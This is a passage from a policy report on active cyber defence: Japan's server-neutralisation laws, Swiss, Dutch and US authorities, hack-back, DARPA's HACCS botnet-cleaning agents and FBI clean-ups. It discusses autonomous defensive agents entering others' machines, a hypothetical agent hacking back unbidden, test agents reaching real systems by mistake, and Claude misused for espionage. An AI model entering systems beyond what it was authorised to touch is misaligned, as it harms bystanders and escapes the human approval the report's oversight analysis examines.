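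### Japan's active cyber defence laws

"Active cyber defence" is the loosest of these terms. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has used it for a programme that blocks malicious web addresses and asks hosting companies to take down fraudulent sites, without breaking into any systems. In Japan, the term covers entering other people's servers.

Japan's 2022 security strategy set the goal of matching the leading Western states in cyber defence, and the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed two laws on the subject in May 2025. The National Cybersecurity Office's official guide to them, *サイバー対処能力強化法及び同整備法について* (2025), describes three pillars, which are sharing information with infrastructure companies, analysing communications data, and "access and neutralisation". Under the third, officials act on systems outside the networks they are defending, usually abroad. Police found that 99.4% of the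 attack-related traffic they observed in 2024 came from foreign addresses, although many of those addresses will have belonged to hijacked machines.

The guide describes neutralisation in three steps. Officers first log in to the attacking server remotely, for example through the flaw the hackers used to capture it. They then list its programs and identify those used for the attack. Finally, they stop or delete those programs, or change the settings to lock the hackers out. @IT's *政府が「攻撃元サーバ」に踏み込む 10月始動「能動的サイバー防御」で何が変わる？* (2026) stresses that neutralisation does not mean destroying the server. The operation closely resembles the external countermeasures of American doctrine.

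Only police officers named by the head of the National Police Agency may act, and only when the need is urgent and an actual or suspected attack would cause serious harm to life, health or property if left alone. They can order the server's administrator to fix the problem or fix it themselves. The prime minister can also order the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, to act jointly with the police, but only if a highly organised and planned attack from abroad targets important computers, such as those of government or core infrastructure, and there is a special need for the military's skills or information. The police's supervisory commission must also request or accept the help.

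Entering a foreign server requires several further steps. The National Security Council's guideline *アクセス・無害化措置の運用に関する指針*, adopted in December 2025, provides for ministers to discuss a general policy first, typically for a whole campaign by one attacker. The National Cybersecurity Office then divides the work between police and military. The police or the defence ministry consult the foreign minister, who checks that international law permits the operation, and seek approval from an independent five-person commission. The head of the police agency or the defence minister commands the operation. There is also a procedure for notifying the server's administrator, and ministers report to the council on what was done.

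The independent commission matters most for oversight. The prime minister appoints its members with the consent of both houses of the Diet. According to The Straits Times' *Pre-emptive cybersecurity laws enforced in Japan amid rising threats*, its head is Hiroko Kondo, a former chief of the Sapporo High Court. The commission must report to the Diet, annually or at other times, how many approvals officials sought and received and how often it made recommendations afterwards.

 

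Officials can skip prior approval if there are exceptional grounds for thinking that there is no time to get it. They must then promptly notify the commission, which can only make recommendations. Software can always act faster than five commissioners, so if speed alone were enough to justify the exception, automation could make it the normal procedure. When the government collects communications data, the laws require software to pick out the relevant technical information and delete the rest at once, without anyone reading it, but a named officer under command still carries out any entry into a server.

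The Japanese government accepts that entering a server abroad might breach another state's sovereignty. It would rely on legal justifications such as necessity, which covers acts that are the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. *「能動的サイバー防御」導入と国際法上の評価* (Yamaguchi, 2025), a paper from the defence ministry's research institute, describes such justifications as arguable and recommends testing measures beforehand to keep their effects within the intended scope.

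Japanese news agencies reported that the neutralisation powers took effect on 1 October 2026, but @IT reported that the police part would follow by November. On either account, both parts should have been in force by December. The communications-data powers start on 23 November 2027, according to Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026). Until then, officials have to find hostile servers using information from companies, foreign governments and their own investigations.

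Within weeks, GMO Internet requested the first neutralisation. Intruders had broken into its remote-desktop service, and some customers reported trades they had not made. Mynavi News' *能動的サイバー防御とは？* (2026) reports that up to 26,739 servers may have been affected and that the company asked the government on 24 October to act against the attackers' infrastructure. GMO is not a designated infrastructure operator, and the government does not have to act on a request. Two days after GMO's request, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said that neutralisation was among the options, as Jiji Press' *高市首相、能動防御「戦略的に実行」＝不正アクセス、来週にも緊急対策* reported.

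Politicians were already discussing wider powers. On 27 October Yuichiro Tamaki, leader of the opposition Democratic Party for the People, suggested that the new system might be obsolete because attackers can use AI without restrictions, according to 日本時事新聞's *国民民主・玉木代表、能動的サイバー防御の法改正を提起 攻撃型AIに備える「2.0」* (2026). In November the government began work on an amendment, mainly to extend monitoring to traffic within Japan. Jiji Press' *通信監視「国内間」拡大軸＝サイバー防御法改正へ検討本格化* notes concerns about the constitutional protection of the secrecy of communications.

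### Switzerland and the Netherlands

Since 2017, article 37 of Switzerland's Intelligence Service Act has given the Federal Intelligence Service a comparable power. The service may enter computers abroad that attackers are using against Swiss critical infrastructure, to disrupt, prevent or slow access to information. The Federal Council, the seven-member national government, decides on each such measure. To enter foreign computers only to collect information, the service needs a decision by the defence minister, who must first consult the foreign and justice ministers. Swiss law therefore requires higher-level approval for disruption than for spying, whereas American doctrine classes both as actions that may serve the same mission.

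A 2017 act allows the Dutch intelligence services to hack into computers, including those of third parties, but requires an independent board to review the minister's permission first. The services complained that this process was too slow against state hackers, who change servers quickly. A temporary act, in force for four years from July 2024, relaxed some of the prior review for investigations of countries with offensive cyber programmes. In exchange, a second oversight body gained binding powers to intervene during an operation. Oversight during an operation may suit autonomous agents better than prior approval, since it is hard to name an agent's next machine in advance, but the overseers would have to keep up with the agent.

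### The American strategy of March 2026

On 6 March 2026 the White House published *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America*, a seven-page document with six priorities. The Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026) finds that each priority mirrors earlier policy. One newer commitment, quoted in Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, is to adopt agentic AI "in ways that securely scale network defense and disruption".

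"Disruption" could mean cutting off an intruder inside an American network, which would raise no question of escalation. It could also mean sending agents into foreign systems. The preceding passage, which Cyber Daily quotes, concerns AI tools to "detect, divert, and deceive" attackers, which fits the first meaning. But the strategy also offers companies incentives to identify and disrupt adversary networks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cyber Strategy Zeroes in on Offensive Cyber, AI Race* (2026), and that disruption clearly takes place elsewhere. The broader reading is more likely, and the Just Security article adopts it.

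The commitment does not settle who would approve an agent's operations. The article proposes that high-risk offensive operations with highly autonomous agents should require executive-level authorisation and a documented risk assessment, as covert action already does. A military mission order that approves a whole campaign could still let an agent choose many individual targets.

The most detailed later rules concern private companies. On 12 August 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that lets vetted American companies operate against foreign criminal groups under government control. Help Net Security's *White House authorizes private US companies to hack foreign criminal networks* (2026) describes two kinds of operation. In a surveillance operation, a company secretly enters a target's systems to collect information, some of which may be for later attacks. In an effects operation, it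 manipulates, disrupts or destroys systems. Both kinds need written approval from the programme's two executive directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security. The directors cannot approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure people, or to amount to a use of force under international law.

Participating companies must post a bond of at least $1 million and be reviewed at least once a year. If a company finds it has mistakenly hit an American's system, it must stop and notify the programme. As reported, the rule does not extend this protection to foreign victims, such as a clinic in Peru whose server the criminals have hijacked. The rule also depends on someone noticing the mistake, which is less likely if an agent is working through hundreds of machines overnight.

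The programme excludes state-directed hackers, according to *US memo lets private firms run offensive cyber operations* (Stanciuc, 2026). This should reduce the risk of a clash between governments, but only if the companies can tell criminals from state hackers, who may be using the same botnet. *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Coker, 2026) reports warnings about both misattribution and escalation. *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Private-Sector Offensive Cyber Operations Against Transnational Criminal Organizations* (Mondaq, 2026) says the agencies had until 11 October to write operating procedures, and cautions that many of the intrusions remain unlawful in the United States and elsewhere.

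### Hack-back by companies

The August programme does not permit hack-back, in which a victim enters or disrupts the system an intrusion seems to come from. According to Mondaq's *Navigating The New Presidential Memorandum On Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026), companies may act only with the government's express approval, direction and oversight. A bank that breaks into a thief's server on its own initiative can still be prosecuted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, which has no exception for victims. Japan's laws likewise reserve neutralisation for the police and the military.

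Members of Congress have tried to change the American rule. Representative Tom Graves introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act in 2017 and again in 2019, but Congress did not pass it. The bill would have given victims a defence against criminal charges if they left their own networks to identify an attacker, interrupt a continuing intrusion or monitor the attacker's behaviour. They would have had to notify the FBI first, and could not have destroyed data on other people's computers. The bill also covered decoy files that report a thief's location. In 2025 Representative David Schweikert proposed instead that the president issue letters of marque, the licences governments once gave to privateers, against foreign cybercriminals.

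Supporters of such bills argue that the police cannot pursue most cybercrime and that companies often have the skills and the evidence. Opponents reply that companies are less able than governments to identify the attacker, cannot weigh the diplomatic consequences, and may harm bystanders. The August programme meets some of these objections by putting officials in charge of approval, though the companies still supply much of the information the officials use to decide.

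An autonomous agent could hack back without anyone at the company choosing to do so. For example, a US hospital might buy a security product that is instructed to stop data theft, and the product might log in to the server holding the stolen records and delete them. The government of the country hosting the server would see an intrusion from the United States. It might not believe that a hospital's software was responsible, particularly now that the US government openly directs private companies to carry out similar operations.

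## What an autonomous defensive agent does outside its perimeter

A defender can take many actions outside its own network that are milder than deleting files on a foreign server. Most of them involve no break-in, and companies and police forces do some of them every day. The table below orders seven actions by how far the defender reaches into systems it does not own, and uses the labels of American doctrine.

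### From shared data to sabotage

| Action | Whose system it touches | Does the owner consent? | Doctrinal label | What the other side can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving shared threat data | The defender's own | Yes | Security or defence | Nothing |
| Scanning the public internet | Any machine that answers | Nobody asks, but the owner has put the machine within public reach | Unclear, arguably exploitation | One connection among thousands in a log |
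| Running decoys that report back | The defender's own, then the thief's | Not the thief | Internal measure, or exploitation if the file runs code | An unexpected outgoing connection |
| Taking over an attacker's abandoned address | The defender's own, once it has acquired the address | The seller does; owners of infected machines do not know | Unclear while the defender only listens | A dead address that answers again |
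| Entering an intermediary's machine | A bystander's | No | Response action or offensive operation (exploitation) | Logins and changed files, visible to the owner and perhaps to the intruder |
| Entering the adversary's own network | The adversary's | No | Response action or offensive operation (exploitation) | An implant or a strange account, if anyone finds it |
| Disabling something there | The adversary's | No | Response action or offensive operation (attack) | A system that stops working |

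Shared threat data consists mostly of addresses, file fingerprints and descriptions of attack methods that other victims have seen. An agent can use this data to block traffic without leaving its own network. The main danger is a bad entry, such as the address of a router used by both a criminal and several hundred ordinary customers.

A scanner sends a short request to an address and records the answer, which may reveal what software the machine runs and how old it is. Companies such as Censys and Shodan continuously scan the whole internet and sell the results, so one more scan attracts little notice. Read literally, the Joint Chiefs' definition of exploitation would still cover a scan by a military unit, because it includes collecting information in grey and red cyberspace. The scan becomes an intrusion once the software uses what it has found, for instance by trying the manufacturer's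 default password on a login page, which for a program is one extra step in the same task.

As described earlier, a decoy file planted at home may end up collecting information abroad. Abandoned addresses differ because the infected machines contact the defender. Malware usually carries a list of internet names or addresses for reaching its controller. If the attacker lets one of them lapse, anyone may register it and receive the infected machines' reports. Security researchers call this a sinkhole.

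In May 2017 the British researcher Marcus Hutchins registered an unused domain name that appeared in the code of WannaCry, a worm then locking up computers around the world. He expected only to count infections, but the worm checked for that name and stopped if it got an answer, so the registration halted most of the outbreak. In 2023 the French company Sekoia paid seven dollars for an address that one version of PlugX, a spying tool linked to China, still contacted. Tens of thousands of machines a day began reporting to Sekoia, which realised that it could also order them to delete the malware. It left that decision to the authorities in each affected country.

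Sekoia stopped about where intelligence gathering begins to require intrusion. With scans, decoys and sinkholes, a defender can learn which machines are infected, when they call in and which version of the malware they carry, but not who logs in to the controlling server, from where, or which victim comes next. That information is on the intermediary's machine, and the defender can ask the owner or the hosting company for it, obtain a court order, or break in. Asking is slow, and sometimes the hosting company is in a country whose authorities will not help. Fairly early in any serious investigation, an agent with a goal such as "identify the source of this intrusion" would therefore have a strong reason to break in.

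Beyond that point the actions are harder to rank. Deleting malware from a bystander's router alters the bystander's property, but it may harm the adversary less than covert access to its defence ministry's network. That access removes nothing, but it may look like preparation for an attack.

### HACCS, a programme to clean other people's machines

In August 2017, the US military's research agency, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), publicly called for proposals to build software that would enter other people's networks and act there autonomously. The call, *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyber-adversary Systems (HACCS)* (2017), targeted botnets. DARPA reasoned that securing the Defense Department's own network would not be enough, because most of the hijacked devices are in grey space. Their owners seldom know about the infection, so the method had to work without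 their participation.

The call divided the work into four parts. One set of teams would find infected networks from their traffic and "fingerprint" them, identifying their devices and the software versions those devices ran. A second set would write exploits, code that takes advantage of a flaw, to get an agent into those networks. A third set would build the agents, which had to move through an unfamiliar network, reach the infected device or a position from which they could cut off its communications, neutralise the malware and then shut themselves down. A fourth team would combine the parts and play the attacker in tests.

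The exploits were to use only flaws that were already public. Programme manager Angelos Keromytis (2017) explained the attraction in slides for prospective contractors, *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems (HACCS)*, citing a Verizon report that attackers' successes came almost entirely from flaws made public more than a year earlier. The flaw that let the hijacker in would usually still be there for the agent to use.

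DARPA set targets for three phases of sixteen months each.

| Measure | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of internet addresses characterised | 5% | 25% | 80% |
| Accuracy of botnet detection and fingerprinting | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Working exploits for known flaws | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Simulated networks in which agents must operate | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Agent code verified | 30% | 75% | 95% |
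| Rules of operation | No target | Formally specified | Formally verified |

Even a test that meets the accuracy target could flag more clean networks than infected ones, because infected networks are rare. Suppose that one network in a hundred is infected and that the test is right 95% of the time for infected and clean networks alike. Out of a million networks, it would correctly flag 9,500 and wrongly flag 49,500, so about five in six flagged networks would be clean. DARPA partly anticipated this by asking for agents that shut down cleanly if they found no botnet, but by then the agent would already have broken in.

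The "rules of operation" were to define where an agent could go and when it had to stop. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that software follows its specification, gives much stronger assurance than testing, but it cannot show that the specification matches the world. A rule against entering hospital networks works only if the agent has correct information about which networks belong to hospitals. DARPA gave the job of identifying them to the detection teams, whose target allowed for errors.

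In answers to contractors' questions, Keromytis said that agents could stay on a device for a limited time to keep new infections out. Stealth was not a primary concern, which makes sense for a clean-up tool and would make its purpose easier for a foreign engineer to recognise. Teams had to minimise side effects and measure any they could not avoid. Keromytis confirmed that grey networks included critical infrastructure such as electrical grids, and left whether and how to act there to the rules of operation.

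One questioner asked whether a defender would need authority for offensive operations to use such a tool. Keromytis replied that doctrine, operational authority and law lay outside the technical scope of the work. Another question was how the owner of a target network related to the owner of a grey one, and the answer was that for this purpose there was no meaningful difference. That is a fair answer from an engineer, but the difference matters a great deal to military lawyers. Removing a botnet that is attacking American networks would be a response action, while a worldwide clean-up of dormant infections, with no ongoing or imminent threat to blue cyberspace, would probably count as offensive.

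Defense One's *DARPA Wants Bots To Protect Us From Cyber Adversaries* reported privacy advocates' objection that quiet clean-ups of devices could violate the owners' privacy, particularly if nobody told the owners.

### What the money bought

DARPA's *RDT&E Project Justification* (2019) records $15.2 million for HACCS in 2018, $19.0 million in 2019 and a request for $22.5 million for 2020. The contracts announced in the press total about $72 million. Packet Forensics, a Virginia company, received the largest share. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Packet Forensics pursues DARPA trusted computing project*, it began with $1.2 million and received two additions of $10 million each. Georgia Tech's *Faster Detection, Cleanup of Network Infections are Goals of $12.8 Million Project* (2018) describes the university's part, a system called Gnomon, which was to keep a constantly updated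 dossier on every address in IPv4, the internet's older and still dominant numbering scheme. Its developers planned to start with data from two American telecoms companies and to use changes in a machine's traffic to detect infections within 24 hours.

Smaller contracts paid for exploits, agents and integration. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Kudu Dynamics joins DARPA trusted computing project* lists $7.9 million for Kudu Dynamics, $7.3 million for Sotera and $6.5 million for Aarno Labs. ExecutiveBiz's *DARPA awards autonomous cybersecurity research contracts to STR, Arizona State University* lists $8.7 million for STR and $7.5 million for Arizona State University, which were chosen from thirty offers.

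DARPA's budget papers describe testing in synthetic and contained environments. The agency intended the finished tools for American agencies with the legal authority to use them. DARPA now lists the programme as complete, without saying which targets the teams met or whether any agency took the agents over. The public record indicates that the United States paid for agents that could enter grey networks and tested at least parts of the system, but there is no public evidence that it released the agents on the internet.

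Producing working exploits has become much easier since 2017, when a thousand was an ambitious target. CVE-Genie, one of the systems that Shahriar and colleagues survey, is a set of cooperating language-model agents that rebuilt vulnerable software and produced verifiable exploits for 428 of 841 published flaws, at an average cost of $2.77 each. Getting in safely is still the hard part. Those exploits ran in an environment built for them, whereas HACCS needed code that would not crash a stranger's router, even one that the detection system had misidentified.

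ECHO, a later tool described in Georgia Tech's 2025 paper *Spy vs. Spy*, uses no exploits. DARPA and others funded the work. Much malware can download updates from its controller. ECHO works out how a given sample does this, then builds a clean-up program that travels by the same route and disables the malware. It succeeded with 523 of 702 Android malware samples. *Spy vs. Spy* presents it as a tool for security teams cleaning up their own networks, but the technique does not depend on who owns the infected phone.

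### Designs that stay at home, and one that allegedly did not

A NATO research group took nearly the opposite approach to autonomy. *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense* (Kott, 2018), written by the group's chair, starts from a vehicle or other platform on a battlefield with poor communications. The platform cannot send its data to remote analysts and wait for instructions, and soldiers nearby will have neither the time nor the skill to hunt for malware. So the defensive agent has to run on the platform, watch quietly, and destroy or degrade hostile software by itself.

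The group's design, *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture. Release 2.0* (2018), includes a worked scenario. A person installs an agent on each of several devices, such as Android phones, and assigns each agent to defend its own device. Hostile software gets onto one of them. The agent there cannot reach its command node, so three seconds after the start of the timeline it tries to contact two neighbouring agents. When that also fails, it acts alone at twelve seconds, blocking or redirecting the malware's communications. The agent has considerable freedom to choose its response but almost no choice about where to carry it out.

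An AICA agent that makes a mistake will probably disable something belonging to its own army. That may be disastrous in battle, but it gives no foreign government a grievance that could lead to escalation. The agent already exchanges messages with other devices and learns from experience, which could lead it to act outside its perimeter. It stays inside because people install each agent and define its task as defending one device.

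DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, held in Las Vegas in August 2016, combined defence with attack. Seven machines competed on an isolated network with no human help. Each received the same unfamiliar programs, looked for flaws, repaired its own copies, and earned points for breaking into its rivals' copies. Defense Daily's *DARPA Announces Preliminary Winner Of Automated Cyber Defense Exercise* named Mayhem, built by ForAllSecure, as the presumptive winner of the $2 million first prize.

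A machine that found a flaw could write a patch or an exploit, and the contest's scoring rewarded both. Nobody's property was at risk, because the organisers had built everything on the network. The contest showed that software could find, patch and exploit flaws at machine speed, but it did not test whether software could judge whose machine it was entering. DARPA's successor contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025, asked teams to find and patch flaws in source code. Team Atlanta won, according to Friedman (2025) in *DARPA, health officials emphasize magnitude of AI Cyber Challenge*.

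Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who leaked many of the agency's files in 2013, alleged in an August 2014 Wired interview with James Bamford that the NSA was working on a programme called MonsterMind. He said it would recognise the start of a foreign attack from patterns in internet traffic, block the attack from entering the United States, and be able to counterattack with no person involved.

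Snowden objected that an attacker in China could make an operation appear to come from Russia, and the automatic reply might then hit a Russian hospital. He also argued that the system would have to examine practically all private communications entering the country. The NSA did not confirm his account, and no published document has shown that MonsterMind could strike back or that anyone switched it on. The allegation rests on Snowden alone, though he had unusual access. His objection about misdirected replies holds whether or not the programme existed.

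### When defensive code ran on other people's machines

Software and police commands have already cleaned strangers' computers, with mixed results. The best-known failure is Welchia, a worm that appeared in August 2003, a week after a destructive worm called Blaster. Somebody, still unidentified, wrote Welchia to enter computers through the same Windows flaw, delete Blaster, download Microsoft's patch, restart the computer and spread to others. Welchia had an expiry date, but it sent out so many test signals to find new machines that it overloaded networks Blaster had not affected. It disrupted the US Navy and Marine Corps' internal network, and in September it shut down the State Department's system for checking visa applicants for several hours.

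Welchia's author apparently meant well, but the worm did damage because nobody could adjust or recall it after its release. Keromytis's slides list Welchia as a warning, along with the Santy and Hajime worms. Santy attacked web forums in 2004, and a counter-worm followed it to close the security hole. Hajime spread through household devices from 2016 and shut out a rival botnet, while its unknown author kept control of the devices. Keromytis judged that active operations against individual botnet machines were feasible in principle but "unreliable and unsafe", and HACCS was supposed to fix those problems.

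In a more deliberate operation in 2008, the US military dismantled an online forum. The Washington Post reported in 2010 that Saudi intelligence and the CIA had set up the forum to watch extremists. Military commanders believed that fighters were using it to plan attacks on American troops in Iraq. The CIA objected that closing it would mean losing a good source of intelligence, but was overruled. The operation also disrupted more than 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas, and angered Saudi officials.

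The people who planned that operation debated it for some time and knew exactly who ran the forum, but they still misjudged what else depended on the equipment. An agent entering a server that belonged to an ally's intelligence service would have acted without any such debate.

Police clean-ups have a better record. In 2019 the French authorities and the Czech company Avast acted against Retadup, malware that had infected Windows computers, mostly in Latin America. Avast's engineers had found a weakness in how the malware communicated with its control server. The French police replaced that server with one that made the malware delete itself when infected machines connected. This removed Retadup from hundreds of thousands of computers, few of them in France, without their owners' knowledge. Brendan Saltaformaggio, who led the work on ECHO, admired the result but called the method extremely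 labour-intensive.

American police have generally worked under court warrants. Since late 2016, federal rules have allowed one judge to approve remote searches of computers damaged by hackers in many parts of the country at once. In April 2021 the FBI used such a warrant to remove web shells, small programs that give an intruder a way back in, from hundreds of Microsoft Exchange email servers in the United States. Agents sent each shell a command that deleted it, but did not repair the flaw that had let intruders in or look for other malware. They tried to contact the servers' owners afterwards.

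The bureau has repeated the approach several times, usually by speaking to the malware through its own control channel:

- In 2023 it redirected the traffic of Qakbot, a botnet of more than 700,000 computers, to its own servers, which told infected machines to download an uninstaller.
- In an operation it announced in January 2024, it deleted the KV Botnet, which Volt Typhoon had used, from hundreds of American routers and blocked them from reconnecting.
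- In September 2024 it took over the servers behind Raptor Train and sent commands that disabled the malware. The operators tried to stop it with a flood of traffic and failed.
- In January 2025 it announced that it had removed PlugX from about 4,200 American computers, using the self-delete command that French researchers had found.

None of these operations caused a known accident on the scale of Welchia, and the reasons seem fairly clear. Technicians tested a short, fixed command on copies of the devices beforehand, and the command did one thing and could not spread by itself. Officials had a judge's approval and kept mostly to machines in their own country. The HACCS call of 2017 also asked for narrow effects and a clean ending, but its agents would have had to navigate unexamined networks on their own.

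Even successful operations often had only temporary effects. The FBI warned owners that restarting a router would undo the protection against the KV Botnet, and researchers reported later in 2024 that the botnet's operators were rebuilding it. A government that wanted lasting results would have to keep repeating such operations, which is one of the better arguments for automating them.

### The case for acting at machine speed

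Some attacks move too fast for a committee to respond in time. In January 2003 the Slammer worm doubled its number of victims every eight and a half seconds and infected about 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Human intruders are slower, but the security company CrowdStrike found that in 2024 criminal intruders took an average of 48 minutes to move from the first compromised machine to another, and 51 seconds in the fastest case.

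AI has begun to remove the remaining human delays from cyber attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that it had detected, two months earlier, an espionage campaign that used its model Claude against about thirty organisations. Anthropic linked the operators to the Chinese state. The AI did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, according to *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026), but people still chose the targets and approved the important steps, and the operators broke into only a few of the targets. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, a paper from the US Army's cyber institute, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues call it the first documented autonomous cyber attack, which slightly overstates the AI's autonomy. They also argue that the technical robustness, trust and governance needed to use such agents responsibly are lagging behind.

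Supporters of autonomous defence point to the speed of attacks, and inside the perimeter their argument is very hard to rebut. If an intruder needs less than a minute to reach a second machine, a defender who waits for a person to read an alert will be too late to stop it. Speed alone seldom justifies acting outside the perimeter, because an agent can cut an intruder's connection at its own boundary as quickly as it could break into the server at the other end, and with far more certainty about what it will affect. The exceptions are attacks that the victim cannot block locally, such as a flood of traffic large enough to fill the victim's connection before any filter sees it.

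The scale of botnets is a better argument for autonomous clean-up. A botnet may contain millions of devices in a hundred countries, whose owners do not know the devices are infected and whose police forces have other priorities. Court-approved clean-ups have reached a few large networks a year. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* predicts that future attacking agents will build their own resilient networks of relay machines and start extra copies of themselves, which would make slow, case-by-case removal even less adequate. Researchers at Georgia Tech also argue that faster cleaning raises attackers' costs until large operations are no longer profitable.

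A defender could have people decide whether to enter machines in each country. The software would find infections and prepare the removal, and an official would approve it for a specific botnet in a specific country, perhaps after calling that country's police. This would be too slow to stop a worm in its first ten minutes, but a delay of a few days would have mattered little for a botnet like the one Volt Typhoon used, which had been running for many months.

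### What is in use and what is still research

Inside the perimeter, ordinary commercial security software isolates infected laptops and locks suspicious accounts without asking a person first, and companies are adding assistants built on language models. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) lists Microsoft Security Copilot and similar tools from Exabeam and Cymulate, which help analysts sort phishing reports, gather intelligence and respond to incidents. Military projects are moving in the same direction. NextGen Defense's *US Tests Cyber Detection Platform* reports that DARPA and the US Army's cyber command have tested CANDOR, a platform for detecting and analysing hostile activity, as a step towards deployment.

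Software already scans, collects shared data and monitors sinkholes outside the perimeter with little supervision. There is no public evidence that any government or company has deployed a defensive agent that decides for itself to enter another party's machine. However, AI agents under test reached real companies' systems by mistake in 2026. The intrusions that governments have acknowledged were carried out by people using automated tools.

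The best measure of how designers currently treat human approval is the survey by Shahriar and colleagues, which compared 47 offensive systems with 35 defensive ones. Of the defensive systems, 30 (85.7%) kept some kind of human approval step, compared with 8 (17.0%) of the offensive ones. The rest could plan and carry out a whole task with minimal or no human involvement.

The contrast comes partly from where the systems run. Most are research prototypes, and an offensive prototype usually attacks a practice network where mistakes do no harm, while a defensive one works with a company's real alerts. The defensive total also includes five systems that only give advice, so they take no actions that would need approval. Still, the survey attributes the gap to a deliberate choice about acceptable risk as well as to technical ability. It found only six papers on incident response, and explains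 the scarcity of fully autonomous response by the consequences of quarantining a machine or disconnecting part of a network.

An agent for external defence would fall between defensive and offensive systems. Its owner would call it defensive, but to trace an intruder through a chain of routers it would need to find weaknesses, break in and move from machine to machine, as offensive systems do. A team building one today would probably start from an offensive design, and so from software that wasn't designed to stop and ask for permission.

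## Why defensive spying can look like preparation for attack

A government that finds a foreign agent in its systems usually has to guess the agent's purpose from the traces. The argument that such a discovery could lead to escalation has five premises:

1. An autonomous defensive agent enters foreign systems.
2. The government that finds it cannot tell defensive entry from preparation for an attack.
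3. That government may respond as it would to an attack.
4. Autonomy makes such entries more frequent, faster and more error-prone, and removes chances for people to stop them.
5. The responses build on each other instead of dying out.

No government is known to use an autonomous defensive agent in foreign networks, so such intrusions are still mostly a forecast. There is much more evidence about how states misread and respond to intrusions, because people have been breaking into foreign networks for decades. Autonomy would multiply whatever danger human operators already create, but that danger would stay small if responses tended to die down.

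### The cybersecurity dilemma

In a "security dilemma", a state that feels unsafe arms to defend itself, its neighbour feels threatened and arms too, and both end up less secure. A roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for security scholars, traces the idea to John Herz in the 1950s and Robert Jervis in the 1970s. Ben Buchanan applied it to hacking in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017).

According to a review in Lawfare, Buchanan argues that attackers need to enter foreign networks in advance, that defenders who want the best protection also need to enter them, and that states regard intrusions into their own networks as threatening even while they carry out similar ones abroad.

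Attackers need early access because a serious cyber attack has to fit its target. Stuxnet's makers first used other software to spy on Iranian systems, and the weapon they then built would have been useless against North Korean centrifuges. Getting in also takes time, because intruders have to find flaws, write tools, obtain permission and move from machine to machine unnoticed. *The Cybersecurity Dilemma in a Nutshell*, an online summary of the book, adds that intruders have to get their bearings again at each stage, so starting fast does not make the later stages fast. A state that starts only once a crisis has begun will probably be too late. The main exception is flooding a target with traffic, which needs no prior access but rarely does lasting harm.

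Defenders who break into a rival's network can learn which servers it controls, what malicious code it is writing and whom it plans to attack next. They can then block the servers, write rules to detect the code and check whether the rival is already inside their own systems. Buchanan thinks the United States depends less on such intrusions than most countries would, because its partnerships with telecoms companies let it watch a large share of internet traffic without breaking in.

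Spies and saboteurs also use many of the same tools. Both need a way in, stolen credentials and some means of staying, and an implant that can copy files can often delete them too. Defense One (2017) considered American implants in Russian networks and asked what would stop a president from using them to weaken Russia once they were working. Even a truthful promise that an implant is there only for defence would therefore do little to reassure Moscow, because a later order could quickly change its purpose.

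Buchanan also explains why the dilemma has not made every intrusion a crisis. Governments generally treat network intrusions as espionage, which they have long expected from one another. They would treat foreign troops stationed inside their borders as an invasion, even if the troops were there only to watch for an attack. Network espionage is more likely to cause trouble when it is particularly threatening or could directly enable an attack.

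### Intrusions made for defence

One of the clearest American cases comes from a document that Edward Snowden leaked. The NSA's defenders wanted to know more about a Chinese hacking group they called BYZANTINE CANDOR, so they asked the agency's hackers for help. The hackers entered the intermediate machines the group used, then followed the group's operators back to five computers they launched intrusions from. They found information on future targets, including biographies of senior White House officials, and the source code of new tools. The NSA could use such findings to guide an automated system that blocks, slows or misleads hostile traffic on networks it protects.

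In mid-2014 Dutch intelligence broke into the computers of Cozy Bear, a Russian hacking group, and watched it for at least a year, Satter and Corder reported for the Associated Press, citing Dutch media. The Dutch team also gained access to a hallway security camera and could see the hackers, according to NL Times. Boing Boing (2018), summarising the newspaper de Volkskrant, reports that in November 2014 the Dutch warned American officials that the group had obtained logins and e-mail from State Department employees, and that US agencies shut the intrusion down within 24 hours.

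These cases strongly support Buchanan's claim that some intrusions are genuinely defensive. They offer less evidence about how the other side reacts, because the public learned of them only years later. A Chinese engineer who had found the NSA on those five computers would have seen that a foreign agency had deep access to a Chinese hacking operation, and could reasonably have expected sabotage next.

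### What the traces reveal

Buchanan and Cunningham (2020), in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, examined how well a target can judge an intruder's purpose. The American military calls the groundwork for a later attack "operational preparation of the environment". A 2010 definition included identifying data, network configurations and physical structures, and securing future access. An ordinary spy would do most of the same things. American doctrine distinguishes spying from this preparation by the commander's intent, which the target cannot see.

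The target has some clues to an intruder's purpose. Industrial control systems hold few secrets worth stealing, so a foothold there suggests sabotage. CISA and its partners relied partly on the choice of targets when they judged Volt Typhoon's purpose. An intrusion that began just before a crisis is also more suspicious than one that began years earlier. An intruder who tests small attacks, sends an implant many more messages than before, or takes little trouble to hide may be planning to act soon.

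Buchanan and Cunningham consider none of these clues conclusive. An attack can come without any extra messages, and routine spying can produce plenty of them. An intruder's purpose can also change. There is some evidence that the hackers who cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in 2015 had started out as spies.

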